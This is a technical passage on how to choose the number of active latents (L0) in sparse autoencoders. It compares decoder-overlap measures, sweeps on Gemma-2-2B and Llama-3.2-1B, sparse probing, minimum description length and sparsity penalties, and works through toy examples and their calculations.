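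Curvature has a similar effect. Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 32 on 150 synthetic surfaces. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, but more strongly curved ones generally left more error, even with the largest dictionary. A few active latents can only describe a flat patch. If d quantities vary locally, a second-order approximation, which includes the curvature, can take up to d + d(d + 1)/2 directions. That is 135 for d = 15 and 377 for d = 26, and they estimated d at between about 15 and 26 for the six Gemma layers with the most data. The error could therefore keep falling well beyond k = 100 even if far fewer quantities were varying, and a bend where it stopped falling would reflect the shape of the surface.

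Given these explanations, smooth curves don't disprove a true L0, but they do count against the simplest version of the idea, which predicts a visible knee. In that version, every token has about the same number of similarly strong features and the dictionary recovers them well.

Accepting the reply also makes the curve much less useful for finding the number of active features. If the coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... continued to 1/40, the vector would have 40 active features instead of 20, but the extra 20 would contribute only 1.5 percent of its squared length. With a few percent of noise, the tradeoff curves for the two vectors would be almost impossible to tell apart. A network whose coefficients shrink gradually with no cutoff would give much the same curve, despite having no definite number of active features.

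## Overlap between dictionary directions: a value near 200 in Gemma-2-2B

A tradeoff curve shows how well a dictionary reconstructs activation vectors, but not whether its directions are the right ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (ICML 2026) examine the directions themselves. They argue that a wrong L0 makes an SAE blend features. If so, its directions should overlap more, and the right L0 should be where they overlap least. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, this method gives an L0 of 200 to 250.

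### What an SAE learns at the wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated synthetic 20-dimensional vectors from five orthogonal features. Each feature was active in 40 percent of the vectors, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f₀, tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated.

A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The SAE moved away from that dictionary, and the latents for f₁ to f₄ each picked up a positive component of f₀ but no components of one another. A bad starting point therefore can't explain the result.

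When f₀ tended not to occur with the others, the same thing happened with the sign reversed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect this to be common in language models, because most topics are unrelated. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

Their larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common feature has a base probability of 34.5 percent and the rarest 5 percent, and the true L0 is 11. They trained SAEs at three values of L0:

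| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the worst |
| 11 | All the correct directions |
| 18 | Many correct directions, and some mixtures |

With too few active latents, training fails because mixing reduces the error. With too many, it fails because several dictionaries can reconstruct the data equally well, and little in training favors the right one.

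Starting training with L0 too low also does more lasting damage than starting with it too high. When the researchers began at an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE learned the correct features, but when they began at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. JumpReLU SAEs showed broadly the same pattern as BatchTopK SAEs, and their L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ.

### Why the correct dictionary has a higher error

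At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 on 100,000 synthetic vectors. An SAE built from the true features and limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much of the variance as the SAE built from the true features.

The usual way of comparing SAE designs has a serious problem. A training method that always found the true features would have a worse tradeoff curve than its competitors at any L0 below 11, so researchers would probably reject it.

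The comparison puts the correct dictionary at a slight disadvantage because its offsets were fixed at zero, whereas a trained SAE can use its offset b to supply the average of whatever its latents leave out. If the coefficients are all close to 1, this difference accounts, by a rough estimate, for up to a third of the gap. Mixing would have to explain the rest.

A two-feature example from the paper shows the mechanism. Suppose f₁ is active alone in 40 percent of vectors, f₁ and f₂ are active together in another 40 percent, and neither is active in the rest. Each has strength 1 when active, and the SAE may use only one latent per vector. With the correct directions, the SAE reconstructs f₁ alone perfectly but misses f₂ whenever both are active. The expected error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

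Replacing the f₁ latent with one that points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ gives an error of 0.308 when f₁ is alone, but only 0.077 when both features are active. The expected error is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154, which is about as low as any single direction can achieve on this data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generalize this to any number of features. Their theorem concerns a TopK SAE that has no offsets and uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. Start with the correct dictionary and tilt the latent for feature i slightly towards feature j, so that its direction becomes (fᵢ + εfⱼ)/√(1 + ε²). Suppose a vector contains both features, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but the limit on active latents leaves no room for latent j. Without the tilt, the SAE misses feature j entirely, which adds mⱼ² to the error. With the tilt, this becomes

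(mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²) ≈ mⱼ² − 2εmᵢmⱼ.

The tilt increases the error on other vectors. If latent i is active and feature j is absent, the SAE wrongly adds a little of feature j, and the error is ε²mᵢ²/(1 + ε²). If both latents are active, the error is ε²(mᵢ² + mⱼ²)/(1 + ε²). The benefit is proportional to ε and the harm to ε², so a small enough tilt always reduces the average error. For example, if both strengths are 1 and ε = 0.1, the error falls by 0.20 on vectors where latent j has no room and rises by 0.01 on vectors where feature j is absent. The tilt therefore reduces the average error even if vectors without feature j are almost 20 times as common.

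So the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, and gradient descent will move away from it.

### Where the theorem and the experiments differ

The theorem predicts more mixing than the experiments found. Strengths are positive, so the term −2εmᵢmⱼ favours a positive tilt for any two features that occur together while one of them lacks room, whether or not they are correlated. But in the five-feature model, the SAE didn't mix f₁ to f₄ with one another, even though they sometimes occurred together. Negatively correlated features mixed with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found no mixing in a test with uncorrelated features.

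The offset, which the theorem leaves out, is again the likely explanation. Once the offset supplies the average of what the latents miss, tilting latent i helps only if the missing part of feature j tends to be larger than usual when latent i is active. That depends on the correlation between the features, and it gives the right sign. A low L0 would then do harm through correlations, and the amount of harm would depend on their strength. Features in a language model are surely correlated, so the practical conclusion still holds.

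The theorem also applies at some values of L0 that the paper would call correct, because its condition holds if any vector has more than K active features, even when K equals the average. The true L0 in the toy model is 2, but if its five features were independent, 32 percent of the vectors would have more than two active features. A TopK SAE with K = 2 would have too few active latents for those vectors. BatchTopK can avoid this, but with TopK the pressure to mix features goes away only when K reaches the largest number of active features in any vector.

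### Measuring the overlap

Nobody can compare the directions of a language model's SAE with the true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a sign of mixing that doesn't require knowing them. They use the *decoder pairwise cosine similarity*, c_dec. For a dictionary with h directions, it is

c_dec = (2 / (h(h − 1))) · Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j,

or simply the average absolute cosine between two directions.

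Mixing raises c_dec because it gives different latents a common component. Suppose two latents represent different features but both also contain a feature g, with weights γᵢ and γⱼ. If all the features are orthogonal, the cosine between the latents is γᵢγⱼ. When both weights are 0.3, the cosine is 0.09, compared with zero for two unmixed latents. Because c_dec uses absolute values, negative components count too.

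In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value. The researchers also tried the *nth decoder projection*. To compute it, they took the dot product of every activation vector in a batch with every dictionary direction, sorted the results and read off a value far down the list. If the latents are clean, most are unrelated to a given vector, so this value should be close to zero. The projection was also lowest at an L0 of 11.

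Both measures rely on the true features being almost at right angles. If related features in a real network have similar directions, a correct dictionary will have some overlap too, and the L0 with the least overlap may not be the correct one. Michaud and colleagues found that latents in real SAEs are much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions are. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, and in the image network Inception-v1 a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours. They wonder whether the SAE was using several latents to cover one feature that occupies more than one dimension. If so, the latents would overlap without mixing separate features.

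c_dec also misses mixing that involves only a few latents at a time. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. If every latent had one partner at a cosine of 0.7, c_dec would rise by only 0.00002. The average for random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions is already about 0.017. So c_dec is good at detecting a common feature that has leaked into thousands of latents, as f₀ did in the toy model, but it can't detect thousands of separate two-feature combinations.

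### The sweeps on Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. They varied L0 and calculated both measures of overlap.

At low L0, overlap was high in every sweep. It fell steeply as L0 increased, then flattened at an elbow near 200. What happened beyond the elbow was less consistent, as the results for the nth decoder projection show:

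| Layer and SAE type | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B layer 12, BatchTopK | Lowest at an L0 of 200 to 250 for every n they tried |
| Gemma-2-2B layer 12, JumpReLU | Elbow at roughly the same L0, but a clear minimum only at n = 16,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B layer 5, BatchTopK | Elbow at the same L0 for every n, but never a clear minimum |
| Llama-3.2-1B layer 7, BatchTopK | Elbow in about the same place for every n, with a sharp minimum only from about n = 14,000 |

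c_dec reached its minima at similar or slightly lower values of L0. On layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum for BatchTopK was at a slightly lower L0 than the minimum for JumpReLU, although by the nth decoder projection, the two were at about the same L0.

The flat region makes the minimum hard to locate precisely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a procedure that adjusts L0 during training to minimize the overlap. It worked very well on synthetic data, but on language models it needed a lot of tuning and easily overshot because the slope was shallow.

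The results are also mixed at very high L0, such as 750. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think a BatchTopK SAE's L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. BatchTopK, unlike JumpReLU, applies one threshold to all its latents, which may be why JumpReLU SAEs seem to work better at high L0. If so, part of the rise in overlap beyond the elbow comes from a limitation of BatchTopK, and where the minimum falls depends partly on the SAE type.

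A minimum is better evidence than the elbows in tradeoff curves, because stretching an axis or extending the plot doesn't move the minimum. This advantage doesn't apply where the curve has only an elbow, as on layer 5.

The sweeps are therefore much stronger evidence that an L0 of 20 or 50 is too low for these dictionaries than that 200 is correct and 400 is too high. The effect at low L0 is large, has a clear mechanism and appeared in both models, while the effect at high L0 is small and varies with the layer, the SAE type and the choice of n.

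We also don't know how c_dec would behave if a network had no definite number of active features, and the toy models can't show this because they all have a true L0. When an SAE uses very few latents per token, each one has to point toward directions that explain a lot of variance, and many latents could then share those directions whatever process produced the data. Running the same sweep on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as Gemma's activation vectors would be a useful control. If c_dec also had an elbow for the noise, the elbow near 200 would be much weaker evidence for a true count.

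### Sparse probing as a check

The main independent check is *sparse probing*, which tests how well a simple classifier can use a few chosen latents to predict human labels for texts, such as whether a text is about sport. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this with 16 latents and with one. Performance generally peaked close to the L0 where overlap was lowest. On layer 12, c_dec agreed better with the one-latent results, while the nth decoder projection agreed better with the 16-latent results.

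This agreement is some evidence that both measures respond to the quality of the latents. c_dec uses only the dictionary's directions and no labels, so there is no other obvious reason for the two to agree.

But a latent's usefulness for probing depends on when it is active as well as on its direction. A latent that activates only on very strong cases of a property will miss many texts with the label, and one that activates on weak cases will produce false alarms. As L0 rises, latents generally activate on weaker cases. So the best L0 for probing could be the one that balances misses and false alarms, even if the directions stayed the same.

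*SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark by the same two researchers, shows this tradeoff on data with known features. As L0 increased, the latents found more of the cases in which their feature was active (higher recall), but a smaller share of their activations were correct (lower precision). We would expect such a tradeoff to make the combined score peak at a particular L0.

Probing also favours distinctions that people have labelled. A network might use features that match no human category, and a dictionary could fail to separate them without scoring lower on this test.

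### The correct L0 depends on dictionary size

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked the SAEs listed on the public sites Neuronpedia and SAELens and found that most have an L0 below 100. They conclude that most SAEs people use have too few active latents. They may well be right, but the range of 200 to 250 comes from one layer of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries with 32,768 latents, while the public SAEs cover various models, layers and dictionary sizes.

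The researchers' synthetic data shows why dictionary size matters. When they train SAEs with only 25 latents on data with 50 features, they give the "true L0" as 7.6 instead of 11. That would make sense if the SAE learns the 25 most common features, because these account for about 69 percent of feature activity in that data, and 69 percent of 11 is 7.6.

An L0 of 7.6 is probably the right target for an SAE with 25 latents, but the process that generated the data still has 11 active features per vector. The 7.6 depends on both the data and the dictionary. If the dictionaries for Gemma are also too small to hold all the features, the same is true of the value near 200. A larger dictionary could have a higher correct L0 because it includes more of the rare features, or a lower one if it used the extra latents for combinations of features.

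*SynthSAEBench* gives a larger example, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have far fewer latents than there are features. They trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45 and describe 25 as a good setting for most of them.

That is well below the true L0 of 34, but it is consistent with the reasoning behind the 7.6 figure. If firing rates fall roughly with the square root of a feature's rank, the 4,096 most common features account for at least half of the activity, or 17 of the 34 active features. The appropriate L0 for this dictionary size would then be between 17 and 34.

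### The right L0 may not be enough

In the 50-feature model, an SAE with the right L0 learned every feature, but no L0 achieved this in *SynthSAEBench*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent as a detector of its closest true feature, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best score at any L0 was about 0.88, from a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the vectors on their own. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels scored 0.974, so the SAEs fail to use some of the information the vectors contain about the features.

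The benchmark also confirms that low error at a given L0 is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but scored low on finding the true features. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs' reconstruction improved while their features got worse. This fits the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, in which good reconstruction often went with poor recovery of the true features.

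Part of the difficulty is that individual features are hard to read from a crowded vector. If k features of equal strength point in random directions in D dimensions, they disturb the reading of any other feature by about √(k/D) of a feature's strength. This is 0.21 for 34 features in 768 dimensions, and would be 0.29 for 200 features in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. Among 32,768 directions, the largest accidental reading would then be about 1.2, higher than the reading for a feature that is present. A trained encoder can do better than plain dot products, and real features don't all have equal strength or random directions. Still, an SAE with 200 active latents seems unlikely to have correctly identified 200 separate features on each token.

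Better training can close some of the gap. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Anthropic's Claude raised the best F1 score on the benchmark from 0.88 to 0.97 while keeping the dictionary size at 4,096. One change was to start training with a high K and lower it gradually, which fits the earlier finding that SAEs recover from a high starting L0 but not from a low one. The researcher who ran the experiment suspects that many of the gains come from over-optimizing for this one synthetic model and plans to test the changes on data with other properties.

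### A dictionary sparser than the true one

The deepest problem with the argument is already present in its two-feature example. The paper compares the correct directions with a single mixed latent, but there is a better dictionary than either. Let one latent point along f₁ and the other along f₁ + f₂. When f₁ is alone, the SAE uses the first. When both features are active, it uses the second. Because f₂ never occurs alone and both strengths are always 1, every reconstruction is exact:

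| Dictionary | Most latents per vector | Average L0 | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| One direction along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.154 |
| f₁ and f₁ + f₂ | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The true L0 is 1.2, since 40 percent of vectors have one active feature and another 40 percent have two. The dictionary in the last row has no error, like the one that generated the data, but it is sparser, with an L0 of 0.8.

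A different program could have produced exactly the same vectors from two features that never occur together, one along f₁ and one along f₁ + f₂. That program's true L0 would be 0.8. We therefore can't determine from the vectors which program ran, however many we collect.

c_dec does choose between them. It is 0 for f₁ and f₂, and 0.71 for f₁ and f₁ + f₂, so it favours the dictionary with an L0 of 1.2. But it does so only because it treats features at right angles as more plausible than features 45 degrees apart. If the second program had produced the data, c_dec would give the wrong answer.

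More varied data makes the choice less arbitrary. If f₂ sometimes occurs alone, an SAE can't build it from f₁ and f₁ + f₂, because that would need a negative coefficient. Uniqueness theorems exclude the example by requiring features to occur in enough different combinations and strengths. A larger dictionary containing f₁, f₂ and f₁ + f₂ could still have a lower L0 than the generating process, at least when the strengths are equal.

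The problem remains when the strengths are slightly unequal. Suppose the two strengths vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Using the combined direction when both features are active then leaves an average squared error of 0.0225. If each active latent adds a penalty of λ to the loss, the dictionary with f₁ and f₁ + f₂ has a lower total loss than the generating dictionary for any λ between 0.0225 and 1.

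If we instead allow an average of 1.2 active latents, the generating dictionary has the lower reconstruction error, because it reconstructs every vector exactly and the other dictionary can't represent vectors with more f₂ than f₁. Training at an L0 of 1.2 or 0.8 therefore leads to whichever dictionary has that L0, so we can't use the result to determine which dictionary is correct.

Such pairs may be common, since many concepts occur only together with a more general one. Every dog is an animal, so a feature for dogs might never be active without a feature for animals. In *SynthSAEBench*, 10,880 features belong to hierarchies in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and the child's strength rises and falls with the parent's. A single direction for a typical parent and child would miss well under 1 percent of the pair's squared length. The benchmark's true L0 of 34 counts the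 two separately, but a dictionary large enough to include these combinations could activate fewer latents and have almost the same error.

Sparse probing might not distinguish the two dictionaries. A latent for f₂ and a latent for f₁ + f₂ are active on exactly the same vectors, so both detect dogs perfectly. Detecting animals takes one latent in the generating dictionary and two in the sparser one, but a probe that can use 16 latents would do equally well with either. A one-latent probe would do better with the generating dictionary if the label is "animal", and with the sparser one if the label is "animal other than a dog".

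The network's later layers might provide a better reason to choose. If they respond to the amount of f₁ in the same way whether or not f₂ is present, it makes sense to say that the network represents two features and that both are active for a dog. But neither c_dec nor the reconstruction error takes into account how the network uses its activation vectors.

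## Choosing the number that gives the shortest description

c_dec favours dictionaries whose directions overlap little. A rival criterion favours dictionaries that describe the data briefly. Imagine a sender who transmits activation vectors to a receiver, who must be able to rebuild each one to within a set error. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each vector, which latents are active and how strongly. The principle of *minimum description length* (MDL) is to choose the dictionary that makes the whole message shortest. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied it to SAEs and call the winner an MDL-SAE. Its L0 is then a candidate for the number of active features.

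### Counting the bits

Picking one entry out of D takes log₂ D bits, because each bit halves the possibilities. If the sender also spends B bits on each coefficient, an average vector costs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D).

A dense code takes many bits to describe because it contains many coefficients. A very sparse code usually needs a much larger dictionary to reach the same error, so identifying each active latent takes more bits. This increase is small, though, because doubling the dictionary adds only one bit per active latent.

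Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the formula with GPT-2, using 7 bits per coefficient:

| Code | Active entries | Dictionary size | Published bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public SAE for layer 8 | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw activation vector | 768 | none needed | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible input of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 |

The last figure doesn't follow from the formula. Naming one of 50,257¹²⁸ entries takes 1,999 bits, and a coefficient adds 7, which gives 2,006. In the comments on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, one of the authors explains that they multiplied 1,999 by 7 instead of adding 7. With the correction, the sparse extreme still takes more bits than the SAE but less than half as many as the raw vector. The three codes also differ in error, as the authors acknowledge. The SAE explains 93 percent of the variance, while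 the other two codes are exact.

The sparse extreme looks much better if the dictionary has entries only for inputs that actually occur. *GPT2 Small SAEs* describes a training run that used 300 million tokens. With one entry per token, naming an entry takes 28 bits and no coefficient is needed, so the message is 50 times shorter than the SAE's.

The bits needed to send the dictionary rule this code out. Each entry contains 768 numbers, or 5,376 bits at the same precision, and the sender uses it only once. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave these bits out because they become negligible per vector when there is enough data. That is fair for the public SAE, whose dictionary adds about half a bit per token, but not for a dictionary that grows with the data.

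Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle*, do count the bits needed to describe the dictionary. They use m × p × log₂ n bits for p directions of length m learned from n samples, and they delete directions that make the total message longer. By their rule, describing the GPT-2 dictionary would take about 2 bits per token, and describing one with 16 million latents would take about 1,150.

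The text itself is an even shorter message. A receiver with a copy of GPT-2 could compute every activation vector exactly from the text, which takes at most 15.6 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such decoders by requiring *independent additivity*, which means that a person can understand each latent's contribution separately and then add up the contributions. They are therefore looking for the shortest description among sums of separate parts. MDL can be used to compare such sums, but not to establish that the network's activations are sums of features.

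### A test on handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the full procedure on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained BatchTopK SAEs directly on the images and looked for combinations of dictionary size and L0 that gave a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. They then rounded the coefficients to about 5 bits each, which changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as it already varied between the SAEs. Finally, they calculated the entropy of each latent's rounded coefficients (the average number of bits needed when common values get short codes) and added up the results.

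The description was long both for narrow dictionaries with a high L0, which learned small fragments of digits, and for wide dictionaries with a low L0, which learned latents that resembled whole digits. It was shortest in between, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The paper plots the L0 at this minimum but doesn't state it in the text.

The experiment shows that description length can have a minimum between the extremes on real data. It is weaker evidence that the minimum is at a true L0, because nobody knows how many features an image of a 7 has. Strokes seem like sensible features to a human reader, but a different tolerance might have favoured longer or shorter ones. For data with known features, Ayonrinde and colleagues cite earlier synthetic experiments by Bricken and others, in which entropy dipped at dictionary sizes that matched the correct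 number of features.

### Does the minimum move?

Suppose three dictionaries have the same reconstruction error. The formula gives these lengths in bits:

| Dictionary size | L0 | B = 3 | B = 5 | B = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100 | **1,500** | 1,700 | 1,900 |
| 32,768 | 84 | 1,512 | **1,680** | 1,848 |
| 1,048,576 | 68 | 1,564 | 1,700 | **1,836** |

The L0 with the shortest description falls from 100 to 84 to 68 as the coefficients become more precise, because a sparser code has fewer coefficients to send. I chose numbers that make the description lengths nearly equal, so the example only shows that precision can change the best L0 when the lengths are close.

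The result also depends on the choice of code. The formula includes bits for the order in which the active latents are listed, which the receiver doesn't need. Ramírez and Sapiro instead count log₂ of the number of possible sets of active entries, plus a few bits for the size of the set. This lowers the total for the GPT-2 SAE from 1,405 bits to about 1,120. It lowers the totals in the table by roughly 525, 420 and 320 bits respectively, so the smallest dictionary now gives the shortest description at all three precisions. An upper bound is therefore unreliable for ranking dictionaries with similar totals.

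On a real network, the differences may be much larger. Gao and colleagues' fitted law for GPT-4 gives the k that each dictionary size needs to reach the same error, here 0.39:

| Dictionary size | k needed | Bits at B = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | about 260 | 5,500 |
| 32,768 | about 130 | 2,900 |
| 65,536 | about 75 | 1,700 |

The order is the same with B = 3 or with the exact length needed to name a set. All three sizes are within the range that Gao and colleagues measured, and the description is still getting much shorter at the largest size. At this tolerance, the law has no minimum near the sizes in the table, and the L0 with the shortest description is probably below 75.

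### The tolerance and the penalty

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that MDL can't pick an L0 for a given dictionary size, because it requires SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. This is a good objection to the procedure used on MNIST. At a fixed dictionary size, error falls as L0 rises, so the shortest acceptable description generally comes from the lowest L0 that meets the error tolerance. Choosing the tolerance therefore in effect sets the count. For 32,768 latents on GPT-4, a tolerance of 0.47 gives a k of 32, and a tolerance of 0.33 gives 512.

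The objection applies only to some forms of MDL. Ramírez and Sapiro also count the bits needed to send the reconstruction error, which lets the receiver rebuild the data to its original precision. An extra latent is then worth adding if it saves more bits on the error than it takes to encode. Their algorithm adds directions one at a time and stops when no addition shortens the message, so each vector gets its own count.

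However, this brings back the sparsity penalty. If the error is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each dimension, sending it takes ‖x − x̂‖² / (2σ² ln 2) bits plus a constant. Adding the cost of the latents and multiplying by 2σ² ln 2 gives

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · L0, where λ = 2σ² ln 2 · (B + log₂ D).

This is the usual penalized loss, with a λ that depends on the noise, the precision and the dictionary size. With B = 7 and D = 32,768, λ is about 30σ². Sending a latent at right angles to the others then shortens the description only if its coefficient exceeds about 5.5σ.

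If a vector has 20 features of strength 1, the MDL count is 20 for any assumed noise level σ below 0.18. But if the coefficients are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on without end, the count is 9 for σ = 0.02, 18 for σ = 0.01 and 36 for σ = 0.005. The count is stable when there is a clear gap between features and noise, and otherwise it depends on σ.

For a photograph, σ has some factual basis because cameras add measurable noise and pixels usually have only 256 levels. Ramírez and Sapiro call their method parameter-free, but they assume the noise variance is known. A network's activation vectors contain no measurement noise, so someone has to choose σ by deciding which part of the vectors doesn't matter.

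One reasonable way to set the error tolerance is to measure how much error the activations can contain before performance drops on the tasks they are used for. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) rounded the activation vectors of DINOv3, an image model, more and more coarsely and gave them to classifiers trained on the originals. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the error reached about 20 percent of the variance, but depth estimation kept 95 percent of its accuracy only up to about 10 percent. Such tests make the choice of tolerance less arbitrary, but the tolerance still depends on the task.

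Fel and colleagues used description length to compare single directions with *blocks*, groups of directions that switch on together. Suppose 16 blocks of three directions are active out of 8,192 blocks. Identifying the active blocks takes about 164 bits, while identifying 48 separate directions out of 24,576 takes about 497. Blocks generally gave shorter descriptions of DINOv3's activations, often with two to four dimensions each. Description length changed little near its minimum, so the researchers trust the overall advantage of blocks more than any particular block size. If blocks are the right unit, counting active directions overstates the number of active features, even when every direction is useful.

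### Short descriptions built from the wrong features

MDL does better than L0 on the earlier example in which f₂ never occurs without f₁. The dictionary with f₁ and f₁ + f₂ has the lower L0, but coding each latent separately takes 1.94 bits per vector with that dictionary and 1.69 with the generating dictionary. MDL's advantage depends on this separate coding, because a code that exploits the dependence between latents needs 1.52 bits with either dictionary.

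Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss a related case, with two features A and B that are each either present or absent. An SAE can learn one latent for each, or add a third for the combination and use the first two only when A or B occurs alone. The third latent always lowers L0, but it shortens the description only if A and B occur together often enough. If each occurs in 10 percent of vectors, the figures are:

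| A and B together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | **0.938** | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | **0.859** |

In both rows, the process that generated the data added A and B as separate features. Under MDL, the best description uses A and B separately when they are independent but uses the combination when they are strongly correlated.

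*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves a more general result, using L0 itself as the description length. If the best SAE at some L0 mixes concepts, an SAE with unmixed latents needs a higher L0 to match its error. The paper's model assumes orthogonal concepts of equal strength, and its description length doesn't include names or the dictionary. The table shows that including names reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

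Description length can also break ties between decompositions with the same L0 and error, as *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* proposes. In the earlier example, the vector (4, 4) could be written as either 4a + 4b or a + 5c. If 4 is a common coefficient for a and b, and 5 is a rare one for c, the first decomposition takes fewer bits to describe. Choosing the shorter description settles which latents are active, though both decompositions have two.

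### A modelling device or a hypothesis

Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, distinguish between sparsity as a modelling device and sparsity as a hypothesis about the signal. The hypothesis implies that L0 has a correct value, while the device leaves it as a free setting. Ramírez and Sapiro developed their method for sparsity as a device, and they treat the probability models behind an MDL code as tools, without claiming that those models generated the data.

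The L0 that MDL selects is therefore "true" in a limited sense. Researchers who agree on the data, the code, the allowed decoders and the tolerance should agree on which of their dictionaries gives the shortest message. That is more objective than choosing k by taste, but the selected L0 can be well defined even if the network has no definite number of active features. An L0 that stayed best across a wide range of tolerances and reasonable codes would be evidence that the network does have such a number. The MNIST experiment used one tolerance, and the GPT-2 figures compare a single SAE with two extremes, so neither provides that evidence.

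## Dictionaries that set their own number of active features

MDL replaces the choice of k with an assumed noise level, which acts as a sparsity penalty. Some newer SAEs are meant to avoid the choice altogether by letting training or a formula determine how many latents are active. To judge whether they succeed, we need to know how a penalty determines the count and when the count stops depending on the penalty.

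### How a penalty determines the count

Take the simplest case, in which the dictionary is already correct and its directions are at right angles. If the activation vector is x = Σ cᵢaᵢ, the loss with an L1 penalty splits into one term per direction:

‖x − Σ zᵢaᵢ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ = Σ [(cᵢ − zᵢ)² + λzᵢ].

Each term is smallest at zᵢ = cᵢ − λ/2. Coefficients can't be negative, so if cᵢ is below λ/2, the best zᵢ is zero. The number of active features is therefore the number of true coefficients above λ/2.

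How much the count depends on λ is then a question about the coefficients. Suppose they shrink steadily, with the r-th largest equal to r^(−0.5). The r-th coefficient survives if r is below 4/λ², so halving the penalty quadruples the count. Now suppose instead that a vector with 768 entries has 20 coefficients spread evenly between 1 and 3, while the other 748 directions contain only noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The approximate counts are:

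| λ | Coefficients must exceed | Count, steadily shrinking coefficients | Count, 20 strong coefficients plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 400 | 139 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 | 37 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Raising the penalty from λ₁ to λ₂ sets to zero exactly the coefficients between λ₁/2 and λ₂/2, so the count stays the same only if no coefficients lie in that range. A count that doesn't depend on the penalty therefore needs a gap between the real coefficients and the noise. Without one, the count mostly reflects the choice of λ. In the example, the gap runs from about 0.2 (four standard deviations of the noise) to 1, so the count stays at 20 for λ from 0.4 to 2.

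The same argument works for other penalties. If the penalty is λ for each active latent, regardless of its strength, a coefficient stays nonzero when its square exceeds λ, and the count in the example stays at 20 for λ from 0.04 to 1. The same fivefold gap between coefficients now produces a plateau over a 25-fold range of λ, so a wide plateau can come from a fairly modest gap.

Superposition makes the gap harder to find because interference from other active features acts like extra noise. In Gemma-2-2B, interference among 200 equally strong features could exceed the strength of a real feature.

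A JumpReLU SAE sets every coefficient below its threshold to zero, so its nonzero coefficients always start some distance above zero, whatever the data look like. This gap therefore doesn't show that the activations have a true number of active features.

### Two sweeps over λ

In their toy model with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed near the true value of 11 over a wide range of λ. This plateau goes beyond the algebra above, because the SAEs had to learn the directions as well as the coefficients. But the data made a plateau likely. Each vector is a sum of orthogonal features with no added noise, so an SAE that has used the active features has nothing left to reconstruct. The result is good evidence that an SAE can find a gap when there is one, but it doesn't show whether real networks have such a gap.

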